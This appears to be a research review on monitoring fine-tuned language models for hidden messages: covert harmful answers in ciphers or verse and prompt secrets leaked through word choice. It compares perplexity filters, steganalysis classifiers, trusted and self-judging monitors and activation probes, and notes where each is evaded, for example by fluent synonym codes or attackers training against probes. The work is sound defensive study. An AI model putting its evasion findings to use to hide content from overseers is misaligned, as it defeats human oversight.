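A message hidden in fluent prose barely changes the perplexity. Suppose an answer of 200 tokens has a perplexity of 10, and hiding the message means replacing ten words with synonyms that are a third as likely. Each synonym adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of surprise, for a total of about 16 bits. That averages 0.08 bits per token, which raises the perplexity from 10 to about 10.6. If the synonyms are as likely as the words they replace, the perplexity doesn't rise.

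Ordinary texts differ from one another far more than this. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) gives figures for a related problem, in which an attacker plants fluent passages in the documents that a question-answering system consults. In one dataset, the ordinary passages had a mean perplexity of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1, while the planted passages had a mean of 12.2 and a standard deviation of 2.1. The AUROC was 0.548, hardly better than chance. It was 0.760 on a second dataset, and on a third a filter for high perplexity missed every planted passage. The planted passages did not contain coded messages, but the results show that a perplexity filter can do little once the suspicious text is fluent. A filter for unusually low perplexity wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would also flag clear and conventional writing.

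*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same contrast for malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads. Perplexity worked extremely well against gibberish strings and poorly against instructions a person could understand.

### Legitimate text that looks scrambled

The same paper warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can have a naturally high perplexity. Customers of a fine-tuning API produce even stranger text for legitimate reasons. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. There are 20 common amino acids, so the single-letter entropy can't exceed log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, and an entropy test could easily misclassify a protein as English. A general-purpose language model, however, can predict very little of the sequence and would give it a high perplexity. A rare language such as Kashmiri causes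 a similar problem if the monitor's model was trained on little of it. Base64 looks like random characters, and programs routinely use it to put images into e-mails and web pages.

A monitor can rule out some of these cases by checking whether the text is what it appears to be. It can decode a Base64 file and inspect the contents, compile code, or try to translate text that seems to be in a foreign language. Each format needs its own check, and a valid file can still contain a hidden message. The provider could also exempt customers who say they work with proteins, but anyone can make that claim.

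Comparing a text's perplexity under the fine-tuned model and the original can't establish whether the text is coded, because fine-tuning a model on proteins would also make their perplexity much lower than under the original. The value of a perplexity flag therefore depends on what the customer uses the model for. Gibberish from a model that answers questions about train tickets deserves immediate attention, but the same perplexity score from a model used in a biology laboratory is very weak evidence of a hidden message.

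### Classifiers trained on hidden messages

Text steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in text, looks for subtler traces, usually with a classifier trained on texts with and without hidden messages. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 such methods. Older ones train a small neural network from scratch to learn typical word sequences or to notice odd phrases. Most newer ones start from a pre-trained language model such as Google's BERT and train a classifier on its internal representation of the text. The survey lists only five that researchers can adapt to today's large language models.

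The test data is also dated. Of the 60 methods, 46 used a collection of tweets, 43 used film reviews and 31 used news articles. Researchers usually take human sentences from these collections as the ordinary texts and have a language model continue the openings of those sentences to produce the texts with hidden messages. A classifier could therefore score well just by recognising machine writing. Such a classifier would be useless to a provider, because all of its customers' outputs are machine-written. Dimgba and Williams point out that success at telling human from machine text is weak evidence of success at the harder task of telling a model's ordinary outputs from its coded ones.

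Dimgba and Williams set this harder task in their own experiment. Two open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, answered questions on ten topics, and they made versions of the answers with hidden messages. They hid some messages in the choice of each token and others in the choice of synonyms or in invisible characters. Their classifier combined 17 measurements, most of them based on the probabilities that two other language models assigned to the text. They always tested it on topics that were not in its training data, and used a separate scanner for the invisible characters.

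| Where the message was | AUROC | Flagged at the strict threshold | Flagged at the sensitive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of each token | 0.986 | 51 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Choice of synonyms | 0.725 | 1 of 104 | at least 72 of 104 |
| Invisible characters | 1.000 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| No message | – | 1 of 104 | 35 of 104 |

The test misses nearly all synonym messages at the strict threshold, despite an overall AUROC of 0.904. A provider could catch most of them by lowering the threshold, but it would then flag a third of its honest customers' answers. Even at the strict threshold, the observed one false alarm in 104 is compatible with a true rate of around 5%.

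The two kinds of message differ mainly in size. The token choices hid one bit per token, so a typical answer contained dozens or hundreds of bits, while the synonyms hid between one and four bits in a whole answer. A classifier trained only on synonym messages did little better, with an AUROC of 0.738, which suggests that a few changed words leave too little evidence in a single answer. A customer who needs a long coded answer can't rely on so small a payload unless the model spreads the answer over many messages.

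The results may not carry over to a fine-tuned model. The classifier was trained on the same hiding methods it was tested on, and its examples of ordinary text came from models that had not been fine-tuned. To repeat this for a real customer, a provider would need examples of messages in the customer's code and ordinary text from the customer's own model.

*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, did no better than random guessing at detecting its hidden messages, even after training for the task. But the sender in that experiment controlled how the model picked each token, which a customer of a fine-tuning API can't do, so the result is best read as the worst case for a classifier.

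### Recovering the payload

A trained decoder tries to read the message, which would be much better evidence than an unusual score. Westphal and colleagues define payload recoverability as the success of an analyst who does not have the key, and measure it in two parts:

R(bits) = best accuracy in predicting the payload's bits from the tokens

R(message) = best accuracy in predicting the message from those predicted bits

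The 32-bit payload in the experiments encodes a four-letter secret. Guessing would get half the bits right on average, but it would recover the whole secret only once in 456,976 tries, because there are that many possible four-letter secrets.

The two parts matter separately because small errors in the bits add up. If a decoder gets each bit right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it recovers all 32 bits in 72% of messages. At 95% this falls to 19%, and at 60% the chance is less than one in ten million. A decoder can do better if the bits follow a pattern it can use to correct mistakes, as when each letter always has the same eight bits.

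Westphal and colleagues first trained decoders on TrojanStego, a 2025 scheme that uses a fixed rule to link tokens to bits. The decoders recovered both the bits and the messages perfectly. When the rule depended on a secret key instead, the decoders recovered both less accurately. Most of the improvement in secrecy came from changing the link between tokens and bits, because the link between bits and letters was still regular enough to learn.

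A high recoverability score proves that a defender can read the code, but a low score doesn't prove that a defender can't. Recoverability is defined by the best possible decoder, and an experiment can try only a few. Westphal and colleagues used two standard types, and another type or a larger set of examples might make it possible to read codes that their decoders could not.

### Where a defender would get examples

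These decoders learned from labelled examples, which are texts whose hidden messages the researchers already knew. A real defender starts with only the texts. If a model leaks secrets from its prompts, the defender can create labelled examples by planting known secrets and collecting the outputs, but only if the planted secrets are in a form that triggers the leak. If a model answers harmful requests in code, the defender doesn't know what the coded answers mean. The best source of examples is then the customer's training file. An auditing agent has already learned a simple cipher from such a file.

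Once a provider has worked out one customer's code, it can generate unlimited labelled examples. *Attention-Augmented LSTMs for Automatic Homophonic Ciphertext Decipherment* (2026) describes this approach for historical manuscripts. A historian who has one key can generate artificial texts with it, train a decoder on them and scan an archive for other documents that use the same key. The decoders were nearly perfect on clean text and performed well on text with copying errors, but the paper leaves unknown keys to future work. A provider could scan all its customers' outputs for codes it has already found. This would catch someone who opened a new account and reused an old code, but not someone who changed the key.

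An analyst can decode simple ciphers without labelled examples. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to substitute the letters of the alphabet for one another, and log₂ of that number is 88, so identifying the right one takes 88 bits of evidence. A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits, but an English letter carries only about 1.5 given the surrounding text. The other 3.2 bits are redundancy, which the analyst can use to check a guess. Dividing 88 by 3.2 shows that about 28 letters are enough in principle, though practical methods need somewhat more. Perplexity can help decode a message as well as flag it. A program can start from a random guess, swap pairs of letters and keep the swaps that lower the perplexity of the decoded text.

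This search depends on knowing what the decoded text should look like. *Rashid* (2026) describes a test where a language model had to undo a letter substitution without knowing that the original was in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. The model consistently guessed English. Its attempts were close to random, scoring below 5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the correct text on a scale from 0 to 100.

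### What current models can decode

A language model might decode a message without any special training, but in 2025 this was still unreliable. *CipherBank*, a benchmark from that year, contains 2,358 decryption problems with nine ciphers. According to *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026), the best of 18 models solved 45% of them. Models solved 60–80% of problems with the simplest ciphers, but most solved fewer than 2% of those with the Vigenère cipher, which switches between several alphabets.

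Some of the errors at that time would have misled a monitor. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a sentence beginning "Patients with hypertension should monitor their blood pressure", which a model decoded as "patience with your expectations should monitor your blood pressure". The decoded text scored 0.95 for similarity, although it had lost the subject of the sentence. A similar error could remove the name of a dangerous substance or target that a reviewer was looking for.

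Models have since become much better at breaking codes. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved a 370-year-old cipher of only 64 numbers within a day in August 2026. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models 49 modern cryptographic schemes with known practical weaknesses, and the models broke between 65% and 86% of them. These schemes are far more complex than any cipher in the fine-tuning experiments, but the models had each scheme's source code and could query the system they were attacking. A monitor may have only a short text and no description of the code. It also has to check many outputs, so spending a day on one message makes sense only after a quicker test has raised suspicion.

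Coded messages are much easier to decode when the type of code is known. In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo et al. found that models could accurately translate enciphered text into English even when they reasoned poorly in the same cipher, and a monitor needs only the translation. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller commercial models the encoding rule along with each text, and all three recovered nearly every message that appeared as an explicit string of Base64 or hexadecimal digits.

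The models' results differed widely when the message was in a pattern of word lengths that the rule did not mention. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 of 158 such messages, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 only one. Gemini had written 153 of the texts itself, so its success may partly reflect familiarity with its own habits. On a mixed set of 72 texts with such patterns, telling the models where to look raised Claude's score from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30. Much of Claude's difficulty was evidently in finding the pattern, which a monitor must also do when the code is unknown.

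A model may also output a message that makes sense instead of the one that was hidden. Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts that Gemini had decoded correctly. Gemini returned the original message 44 times and the altered one only four times. A defender can check for such errors by encoding the proposed message again and comparing the result with the text. The two should match exactly for a simple letter cipher, but when a message is hidden in prose, the defender can check only the features that carry it. A wrong message can then easily match by chance if the hidden message is only a bit or two long.

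## A benchmark comparison of monitors on cipher-trained models

Scores from experiments that use different texts and codes are hard to compare. In August 2025 Youstra and colleagues released the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR), which tests several monitors on the same fine-tuned models. A good monitor has to flag encoded harmful requests without flagging customers who fine-tuned a model for an honest purpose. A simple activation probe performed best overall, but the benchmark's design leaves it unclear what the probe had learned to recognise.

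### The models and their codes

Youstra and colleagues made each model by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on a different dataset. Meta released this 70-billion-parameter model in 2024 with public weights, so researchers can read its activations. Each harmless copy learned from general conversation, questions and answers about proteins and enzymes, a stronger model's answers, or MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

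Seven more copies each learned to answer harmful requests in one code. Three of them replace each letter with another and differ only in which letter stands for which. A fourth writes each character as the number that computers use for it, and a fifth replaces each letter with its position in a grid. The last two write short lines of verse, one with the message in the first word of each line and the other with it in the last. To confirm that the attacks worked, the researchers decoded the models' answers and graded how useful they were to someone with harmful aims.

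The harmful test requests come from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful instructions. The cipher-trained models received encoded versions of these requests, while the harmless models received some in plain English because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

Three of the seven codes did not appear in the probe's training data. Two of these, a letter substitution and the last-word verse, closely resemble codes that did. The third, the grid cipher, was meant to represent an unfamiliar family, but the paper calls it "another simple substitution cipher", and the probe had already trained on ciphers that replace letters with other letters or numbers. CIFR is therefore good evidence about transfer between related codes but weak evidence about new kinds of code.

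### The four monitors

The simplest monitor is OpenAI's moderation classifier, a small language model that scores a text for several categories of harm. It receives no instructions about codes.

The trusted monitor is a Claude Sonnet model from October 2024. Its prompt describes the kinds of harm to look for, including encoded instructions, and gives three unsafe examples, one of which is a coded request, and two safe ones. The model must answer with a single word, "SAFE" or "UNSAFE", and choose "UNSAFE" in any doubtful case. The prompt does not explain the customer's code.

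For self-judgement, the researchers gave a similar prompt to the fine-tuned model itself, which acts as the untrusted monitor. It writes a detailed analysis of the input and its potential response, then a verdict.

The probe uses the model's activations. Llama 3.1 70B processes a text in 80 layers, each of which represents every token by 8,192 numbers. The probe takes the numbers for the last token of the input at layer 32, because the last token's activations can reflect everything before it. In its standard form, a linear probe computes

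p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w · h is the sum of each activation times its weight. The formula turns that sum into a score between 0 and 1, and the provider flags any input that scores above a chosen threshold.

Training the probe means finding the w and b that best separate harmful from harmless examples. Youstra and colleagues trained one probe on activations from eight models together, four harmless and four cipher-trained. They credit this pooling for the probe's success on new codes. The choice of layer mattered little, since accuracy fell only near the start and end of the network. Running the probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed the activations. In a sign of wider interest, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's content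 filters, cites CIFR among earlier work on linear probes.

### Results

The table gives each monitor's accuracy on the seven codes. Every coded request was harmful, so accuracy equals the detection rate.

| Code | Moderation classifier | Trusted model | Self-judgement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers for characters | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Letter substitution 1 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
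| Letter substitution 2 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Letter substitution 3 (new to the probe) | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| Grid cipher (new to the probe) | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Verse, message in first words | 0.000 | 0.458 | 0.874 | 1.000 |
| Verse, message in last words (new to the probe) | 0.002 | 0.807 | 0.885 | 0.993 |

The moderation classifier caught almost nothing, even in the verse, where the words of the harmful request are in plain English at the start or end of each line.

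The trusted model flagged every request that looked like gibberish, but it may have done so without being able to read them. Its prompt described encoded text as a danger and told it to treat doubtful cases as unsafe, so it only needed to notice that a text was scrambled. When the message was in verse, the model missed 54% of requests in one code and 19% in the other.

Self-judgement did much better on the first-word verse (87.4% against 45.8%), probably because the fine-tuned model had learned where the message was hidden. It still missed more than a tenth of the requests in each verse code. These models had not been trained to deceive a monitor, so the scores are for cooperative models.

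The probe had a clear advantage only on the verse. On the letter substitution that was new to the probe, it missed 3.2% of requests, while the trusted model missed none.

On the seven harmless models in the comparison, the probe's accuracy was at least 0.996. The trusted model scored between 0.830 and 0.997, self-judgement between 0.860 and 0.999, and the moderation classifier between 0.659 and 0.998. An error on these models can be a false alarm or a missed request in plain English. The moderation classifier raised very few false alarms, so most of its errors were probably missed requests.

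Youstra and colleagues also compared the monitors' detection rates with their false positive rates, using three thresholds for the probe:

| Monitor | Average detection rate | Detection rate on the hardest code | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, threshold 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 5.8% |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Probe, threshold 0.8 | 96.8% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| Trusted model | 95.1% | 45.8% | 2.6% |
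| Self-judgement | 93.6% | 31.6% | 1.2% |
| Moderation classifier | 3.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

These figures do not fully match the first table. The lowest detection rate for self-judgement is 31.6% here and 87.4% in the first table. The probe's lowest rate is 98.7% here, at the middle threshold, and 96.8% in the first table. The probe does best on the hardest code in both, but the self-judgement figures should be read with particular caution.

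The threshold matters a lot when misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 of a provider's 100,000 requests are harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe would flag nearly all of them along with about 500 harmless requests, so one flag in six would be correct. At 0.2, it would flag about 5,800 harmless requests, and fewer than one flag in fifty would be correct. At 0.8, it would catch about 97 harmful requests, with at most about 50 false alarms, allowing for rounding. A provider that wants to block answers automatically would probably choose the highest threshold and accept a few misses.

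### Training the probe on ciphers

When Youstra and colleagues trained the probe only on plain text, it had limited success at detecting harm in enciphered text. Adding one cipher that writes characters as numbers to the training data improved detection sharply. Each further cipher brought a smaller gain, and accuracy was above 99% once the training data included at least two ciphers.

The plain-text probe was somewhat useful. The paper's chart of overall accuracy starts at 93%, so even the weakest version was right most of the time. But overall accuracy averages over many easier cases, so it can hide a serious failure on one code.

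*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* tested a different kind of probe, which needed no retraining. Its AUROC on enciphered text rose from about 0.60 to 0.99 once Llama 3.1 had learned the ciphers. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Fine-tuning could shift all of a probe's scores down, which would cause misses at a fixed threshold but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

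This matters to a provider because a new customer may use a code that no probe was trained on. If a probe trained on one or two known ciphers can detect the rest, the provider can build it in advance. Otherwise, the provider has to discover each new kind of code before training a probe to detect it.

### Harm or merely code

CIFR contains harmless requests in plain language and harmful requests in both plain language and code, but no harmless requests in code. Youstra and colleagues left harmless use of the cipher-trained models "undefined" in both the probe's training data and the tests.

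A probe could therefore get a perfect score by flagging harmful plain text and all coded text, including harmless requests such as one for a soup recipe. The improvement from adding one cipher to the training data is equally consistent with the probe learning to recognize harm in coded text and with it learning to treat all coded text as harmful.

The results on the protein models rule out the simplest version of this shortcut, because protein sequences look like gibberish and the probe almost never made a mistake on those models. However, the probe's training data included other protein data labelled as harmless. None of the harmless models specialised in poetry, so the benchmark cannot show whether the probe, or any other monitor, would wrongly flag a customer whose model writes harmless poetry.

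Researchers could easily add the missing test by encoding ordinary questions in each cipher, sending them to the cipher-trained models and counting how many the monitors flag. A probe that detects harm should not flag an encoded soup recipe. The same test would show whether self-judgement depends on the content of a message or only on its format.

A provider might still want a monitor that detects codes rather than harm, since few customers have a good reason to converse in cipher. But for scrambled text, the provider could get much the same warning by counting characters per token, without reading activations. The probe would be most useful on verse and other fluent codes, where false alarms would also be most likely to affect innocent customers.

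The *Segment-Level Coherence* experiment provides some outside evidence that probes can detect harm itself. Its probe performed close to chance before the model learned the ciphers. If only the harmful texts had been in cipher, the probe could probably have distinguished them from the harmless ones by their strange appearance. Its low starting score therefore suggests that it later responded to meaning. This supports the general idea behind CIFR's probe but does not show that CIFR's probe works the same way.

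### A hundred directions

Youstra and colleagues also investigated how many independent signs of harm the activations contain. A linear probe measures activations along one direction, given by its weights. After fitting the first probe, the researchers removed its direction from the activations and fitted a second probe to the remainder. They repeated this 500 times. Each of the first 100 or so directions separated harmful from harmless inputs almost perfectly, and later ones still did better than chance until about the 300th.

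They conclude that harm occupies many dimensions of the model's activations, so a probe that uses one direction may miss harm along another. This would be a reason to combine several probes. But we would also expect this result if the two groups differed in many ways besides harm. The coded requests came from different models, used different characters and had no harmless counterparts. Any of these differences could produce a direction that separates the groups.

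The researchers tested whether the directions affect behaviour by pushing the model's activations along them and observing its answers. Some pushes made the model begin to answer a harmful request it normally refused, while its response to a harmless request did not change meaningfully. This suggests that the directions causally affect refusal. However, pushing either way along the same line weakened the refusal. If the line simply ran from harmless to harmful, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects. The weakening may have been partly due to disturbing the activations at all, and a comparison with pushes in random directions would help to settle this.

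### Learning the phrasing

A probe can also learn how harmful requests are usually worded. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain-language requests to several models, including Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. One probe for that model was 99.6% accurate on new examples from its training datasets but recognised only 16.7% of the harmful requests from AdvBench.

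To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful parts of requests with harmless ones and kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged about 79% of the harmless versions of AdvBench requests. When the researchers reworded those versions, the probe classified 96% correctly, so it had evidently relied on the form of the request. The model itself classified 99.8% of the original AdvBench requests correctly when asked directly, so it could recognise the harm even though the probe did not use that knowledge well.

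CIFR trains its probe on a wider range of models and data, which may make the probe more robust. None of the test prompts appeared in the training data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising prompts. But new prompts from the same collection often share a style, and CIFR takes its harmful test requests only from AdvBench. A stronger test would take them from a collection not used in training and match each one with a harmless request of similar wording.

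### Attackers who know the defence

Youstra and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, who knows about the monitor and changes the fine-tuning to avoid it. CIFR's figures therefore apply to customers who hide from a content filter and take no further precautions. Self-judgement is the monitor most exposed to an adaptive attacker, because the customer trains the model that does the judging.

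The verse codes are also among the simplest kinds of steganography, because they leave every word of the message visible. CIFR does not include codes that spread a payload over many small word choices. Westphal and colleagues took inspiration from CIFR when they designed probes to detect payloads in fluent text.

The monitoring models are old by the standards of late 2026. The trusted model is two years old, and newer models are much better at breaking codes, so its score of 0.458 on the first-word verse poorly predicts how a current model would score. The prompt also left out examples from the customer's training file, although a provider could show them to the monitor. Rerunning the benchmark with a current model and those examples would test trusted monitoring more fairly.

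### The cost of speaking in cipher

If using a code makes a model much less capable, its coded answers may be too poor to help an attacker with difficult tasks. Youstra and colleagues measured this loss of capability with ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, in plain English and in a letter-substitution cipher. Most questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. The last column shows how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained in cipher.

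| Model | Accuracy in plain English | Accuracy in cipher | Advantage over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.4% | 24% | none |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.4% | 45% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.8% | 61% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 96.3% | 70% | 63% |

The smallest model answered most questions correctly in English but did no better than guessing in cipher. GPT-4's accuracy was 26 percentage points lower in cipher than in English, less than half the smallest model's drop. Given this trend, the researchers chose the 70-billion-parameter Llama for the benchmark, because a smaller model would not have been a realistic threat.

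Scores depend on training as well as model size. Halawi and colleagues got scores between 67% and 84% from GPT-4 on the same questions in a similar cipher, depending on how they trained it. That range is wider than the gap between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B in the table, so their order means little. There is stronger evidence that small models fail, since Halawi and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored close to chance.

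Some ciphers now reduce a model's capability only slightly. *Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports losses below 5% on reasoning tests for larger models, compared with more than 25% in earlier work. Providers therefore can't count on a cipher to weaken a capable model enough to make it harmless.

Even a model that is fluent in a code may perform worse when a task requires a long chain of reasoning. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compared three skills: hiding a known message in ordinary-looking text, reasoning openly in an illegible code, and working through a hidden problem inside text about something else. In one experiment, a model with 35 billion parameters learned the first two almost perfectly. On the third, it encoded only 69% of the intermediate results correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.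 It usually got the first step right but was near chance from the third step onward.

With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, some models learned to reason in hidden form. This took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as learning to hide a known message, and several combinations of model and task never succeeded. The difficulty largely disappeared when the visible task left the model many arbitrary choices, such as which ways of packing a set of items to try. On the packing task, GPT-5.5 without fine-tuning solved 92% of the hidden problems, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately.

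For a provider, this suggests that a fluent code is more dangerous for requests a model can answer from memory than for those that require extended written reasoning. The boundary is uncertain, because Schulz and colleagues mostly hid information in formatting and did not test verse. A model can also do some reasoning in its activations without writing it down, and more capable models may need less written reasoning for the same task.

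## Experiments that read the model's internal activations

A model that answers a coded request has to work out what the request means, so the meaning must be present somewhere in its activations. CIFR's probe depends on this idea, but the benchmark could not show whether the probe was responding to the meaning of the text or to its encoded appearance. Other experiments test the idea more directly, and some cover a harder case, in which the message is hidden in fluent prose and the attacker has trained the model to evade the probe.

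### English inside a cipher

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and then answer in English. They then tried to recover the reasoning from the model's activations, without using the cipher or the original model.

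The main tool was the logit lens. A language model normally turns the activations of its last layer into a prediction of the next token. The logit lens applies the same final step to an earlier layer, which shows what the model would output if it stopped there. In the later-middle layers, the most likely token was often the English translation of the word the model was about to write in cipher. The match was best around layer 58 of 80.

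In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state where the US president in 1905 was born. The visible reasoning was scrambled, but the logit lens at layer 58 produced "so figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". A small language model turned such fragments into readable paragraphs, and a larger one scored how closely each paragraph matched the real reasoning. Paragraphs from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40, and the score improved further when Fang and Marks kept only the lens's high-confidence tokens.

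They also built probes for particular people and places from plain text. For a question about the first American woman in space, for example, they recorded the model's activations on the name "Sally Ride" and compared them with its activations during the coded reasoning. The similarity peaked where the coded text mentioned her. The model therefore represented her in much the same way in cipher as in English, so a probe trained on plain text might work on coded text.

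If the logit lens worked on a customer's code, a provider could read the message as well as flag it. But ROT-13 replaces each English letter with one other letter, and the model learned it from translations of its own English reasoning. Fang and Marks point out that this kind of training may preserve the original model's English representations, and that a more complex code might not correspond to English as closely. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two newer kinds of tool that go further than the logit lens. Natural language autoencoders and activation oracles use fine-tuned copies of a model to describe its activations in English or answer questions about them.

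A monitor of ordinary text gains little from using the activations of the model that wrote it. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) found that using them raised the AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. A provider could therefore monitor a plain-language conversation by having almost any capable model read it and probing that model's activations. The choice of model matters far more when the conversation uses a code that only the customer's model has learned.

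### A probe that needs no retraining

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, researchers trained a probe on plain-text conversations to recognise requests for help with biological weapons. They then tested the same probe on text in five ciphers, comparing its results on activations from the original Llama 3.1 8B with its results on activations from copies that had learned to read each cipher.

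| Cipher | AUROC, original model | AUROC, model that had learned the cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers for characters | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Reordered letters within words | 0.620 | 0.988 |
| Grid positions for letters | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 0.642 | 0.989 |
| Letter substitution | 0.615 | 0.987 |

The AUROC on plain text was 0.999, so the cipher reduced it very little. Three other probe designs gave similar results, between 0.57 and 0.67 for the original model and between 0.96 and 0.99 for the copies. The improvement evidently came from the model's ability to read the text rather than from a particular kind of probe.

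The probe scores every token with a linear formula and averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens. In training, a conversation's score is the average of its eight highest window scores. A single alarming word is therefore less likely to trigger a flag, as when a novelist asks for help naming a fictional disease. The probe also takes little compute to run, with about 262,000 parameters, compared with roughly 90 million extra parameters for a fine-tuned language-model classifier.

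The test probably also included harmless text in cipher, though the paper does not state this outright. It says that the researchers applied each cipher to the users' messages and mentions no exception for harmless ones, and the low scores on the original model also suggest this. The paper gives no separate false positive rate for harmless ciphered text. Sel and colleagues did test a plain-text probe on both harmful and harmless ciphered text, and found that harmful content became detectable once the model had learned the cipher.

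The harmless examples may also have been easy to distinguish from the harmful ones. *Segment-Level Coherence* has two biology test sets, one with general chatbot conversations as the harmless examples and the other with conversations about biology. The average AUROC over both was 0.982 in plain text, so the 0.999 in the cipher experiment probably comes from the first set. If so, the experiment shows that the probe can distinguish a coded request for a weapon from coded small talk, but doesn't show whether it can distinguish one from a coded question about vaccines.

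The researchers also used a second score that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. On plain text, the probe scored 0.96 for the set with general conversations but only 0.68 for the set with biology conversations. They did not report this score for the ciphers. Most of the probes they tested also flagged harmless discussions of a video game about spreading a plague.

The copies of Llama had learned the ciphers from general conversations. A customer engaged in covert malicious fine-tuning would also train the model to comply with harmful requests, which might change how the model represents those requests. The researchers also did not test an attacker who knows about the probe.

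### Planting secrets

Training a probe to detect harm requires examples of harm. Westphal and colleagues developed a different test for models that use word choice to leak secrets from their prompts. The defender writes the secrets and so has a correct answer to check the probe against.

The researchers generated 1,000 random four-letter strings and added each to one of five generic instructions, such as a request to explain a concept. They recorded the model's activations at four layers while it wrote 32 tokens in response. They trained probes on 800 of the samples to predict the string and tested them on the other 200. Then they repeated the procedure with the original model.

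The comparison is necessary because any model retains some information about a prompt it has read. While explaining a concept, only a leaking model needs the string to choose each token. If a probe can recover the string much better from the customer's model than from the original, the customer's model is probably using it.

Westphal and colleagues used two kinds of probe, which differ in what the defender must know. One kind requires knowing how the leaked bits correspond to tokens, and uses a separate classifier to predict each of the 32 bits from the activations at the matching token. At the last layer, these classifiers got 95–100% of the bits right on most of the leaking models and about 60% on the original models. Accuracy was similar on the leaking and original models in the middle layers, and differed only towards the end of the network, where the model determines its next token.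 One of the four coding schemes did not follow this pattern.

The result is less useful than it looks, because a defender who knows the scheme can usually decode the output directly. The more realistic probe assumes no such knowledge. Language models represent each letter by a list of numbers called an embedding, and this probe uses a linear formula to predict the embeddings of the secret's letters from the activations at all 32 tokens. The researchers scored it by cosine similarity:

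cos(p, s) = (p · s) / (|p| · |s|)

Here p is the prediction and s is the secret's true embedding. The score is 1 if p and s point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The score was higher for the leaking models than for the original ones with every coding scheme, though the gap was smaller than for the bit classifiers and less clear for one version of Mistral's Ministral 8B.

To check whether the signal was a side effect of training a model only to leak, the researchers repeated the test on 16 models that were also trained on ordinary tasks. The bit classifiers were at least 96% accurate on 15 of them, and the embedding probe did better on all 16 than on the original model. In one case the cosine similarity rose from 0.18 to 0.51.

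### When the text cannot be decoded

The probes might simply be picking up the same pattern that a decoder could find in the text. To rule this out, Westphal and colleagues trained models whose output still depended on the secret but in a scrambled form that outsiders could not turn back into the secret. (The paper says that not even someone with the key could decode it. But there are only 456,976 possible secrets, so a person with the key could probably try them all.)

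The bit classifiers did clearly better than on the original model in only three of eight cases. The embedding probe held up well, except on the Ministral models in which the researchers had retrained all the weights. With one of the two scrambled codes, its cosine similarity was as follows:

| Model | Original | Small set of added weights trained | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
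| Ministral 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

A defender can therefore sometimes detect a leak through the activations even when the text shows no sign of it. The test failed on Ministral, however, and would have cleared that model. In the main experiments, retraining all of Ministral's weights badly damaged its general abilities, which might drive users away before they revealed many secrets.

For the test to work, the planted secrets must look like the ones the model has learned to leak. The instructions in these experiments were new to the models, but the researchers labelled each secret the same way as in training. A real defender would have to guess the label or find it in the customer's training file.

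### An attacker who trains against the probe

*Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether an attacker who expects such probes can defeat them. It used five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters each. The secrets were now strings of any four printable characters, giving about 81 million possibilities.

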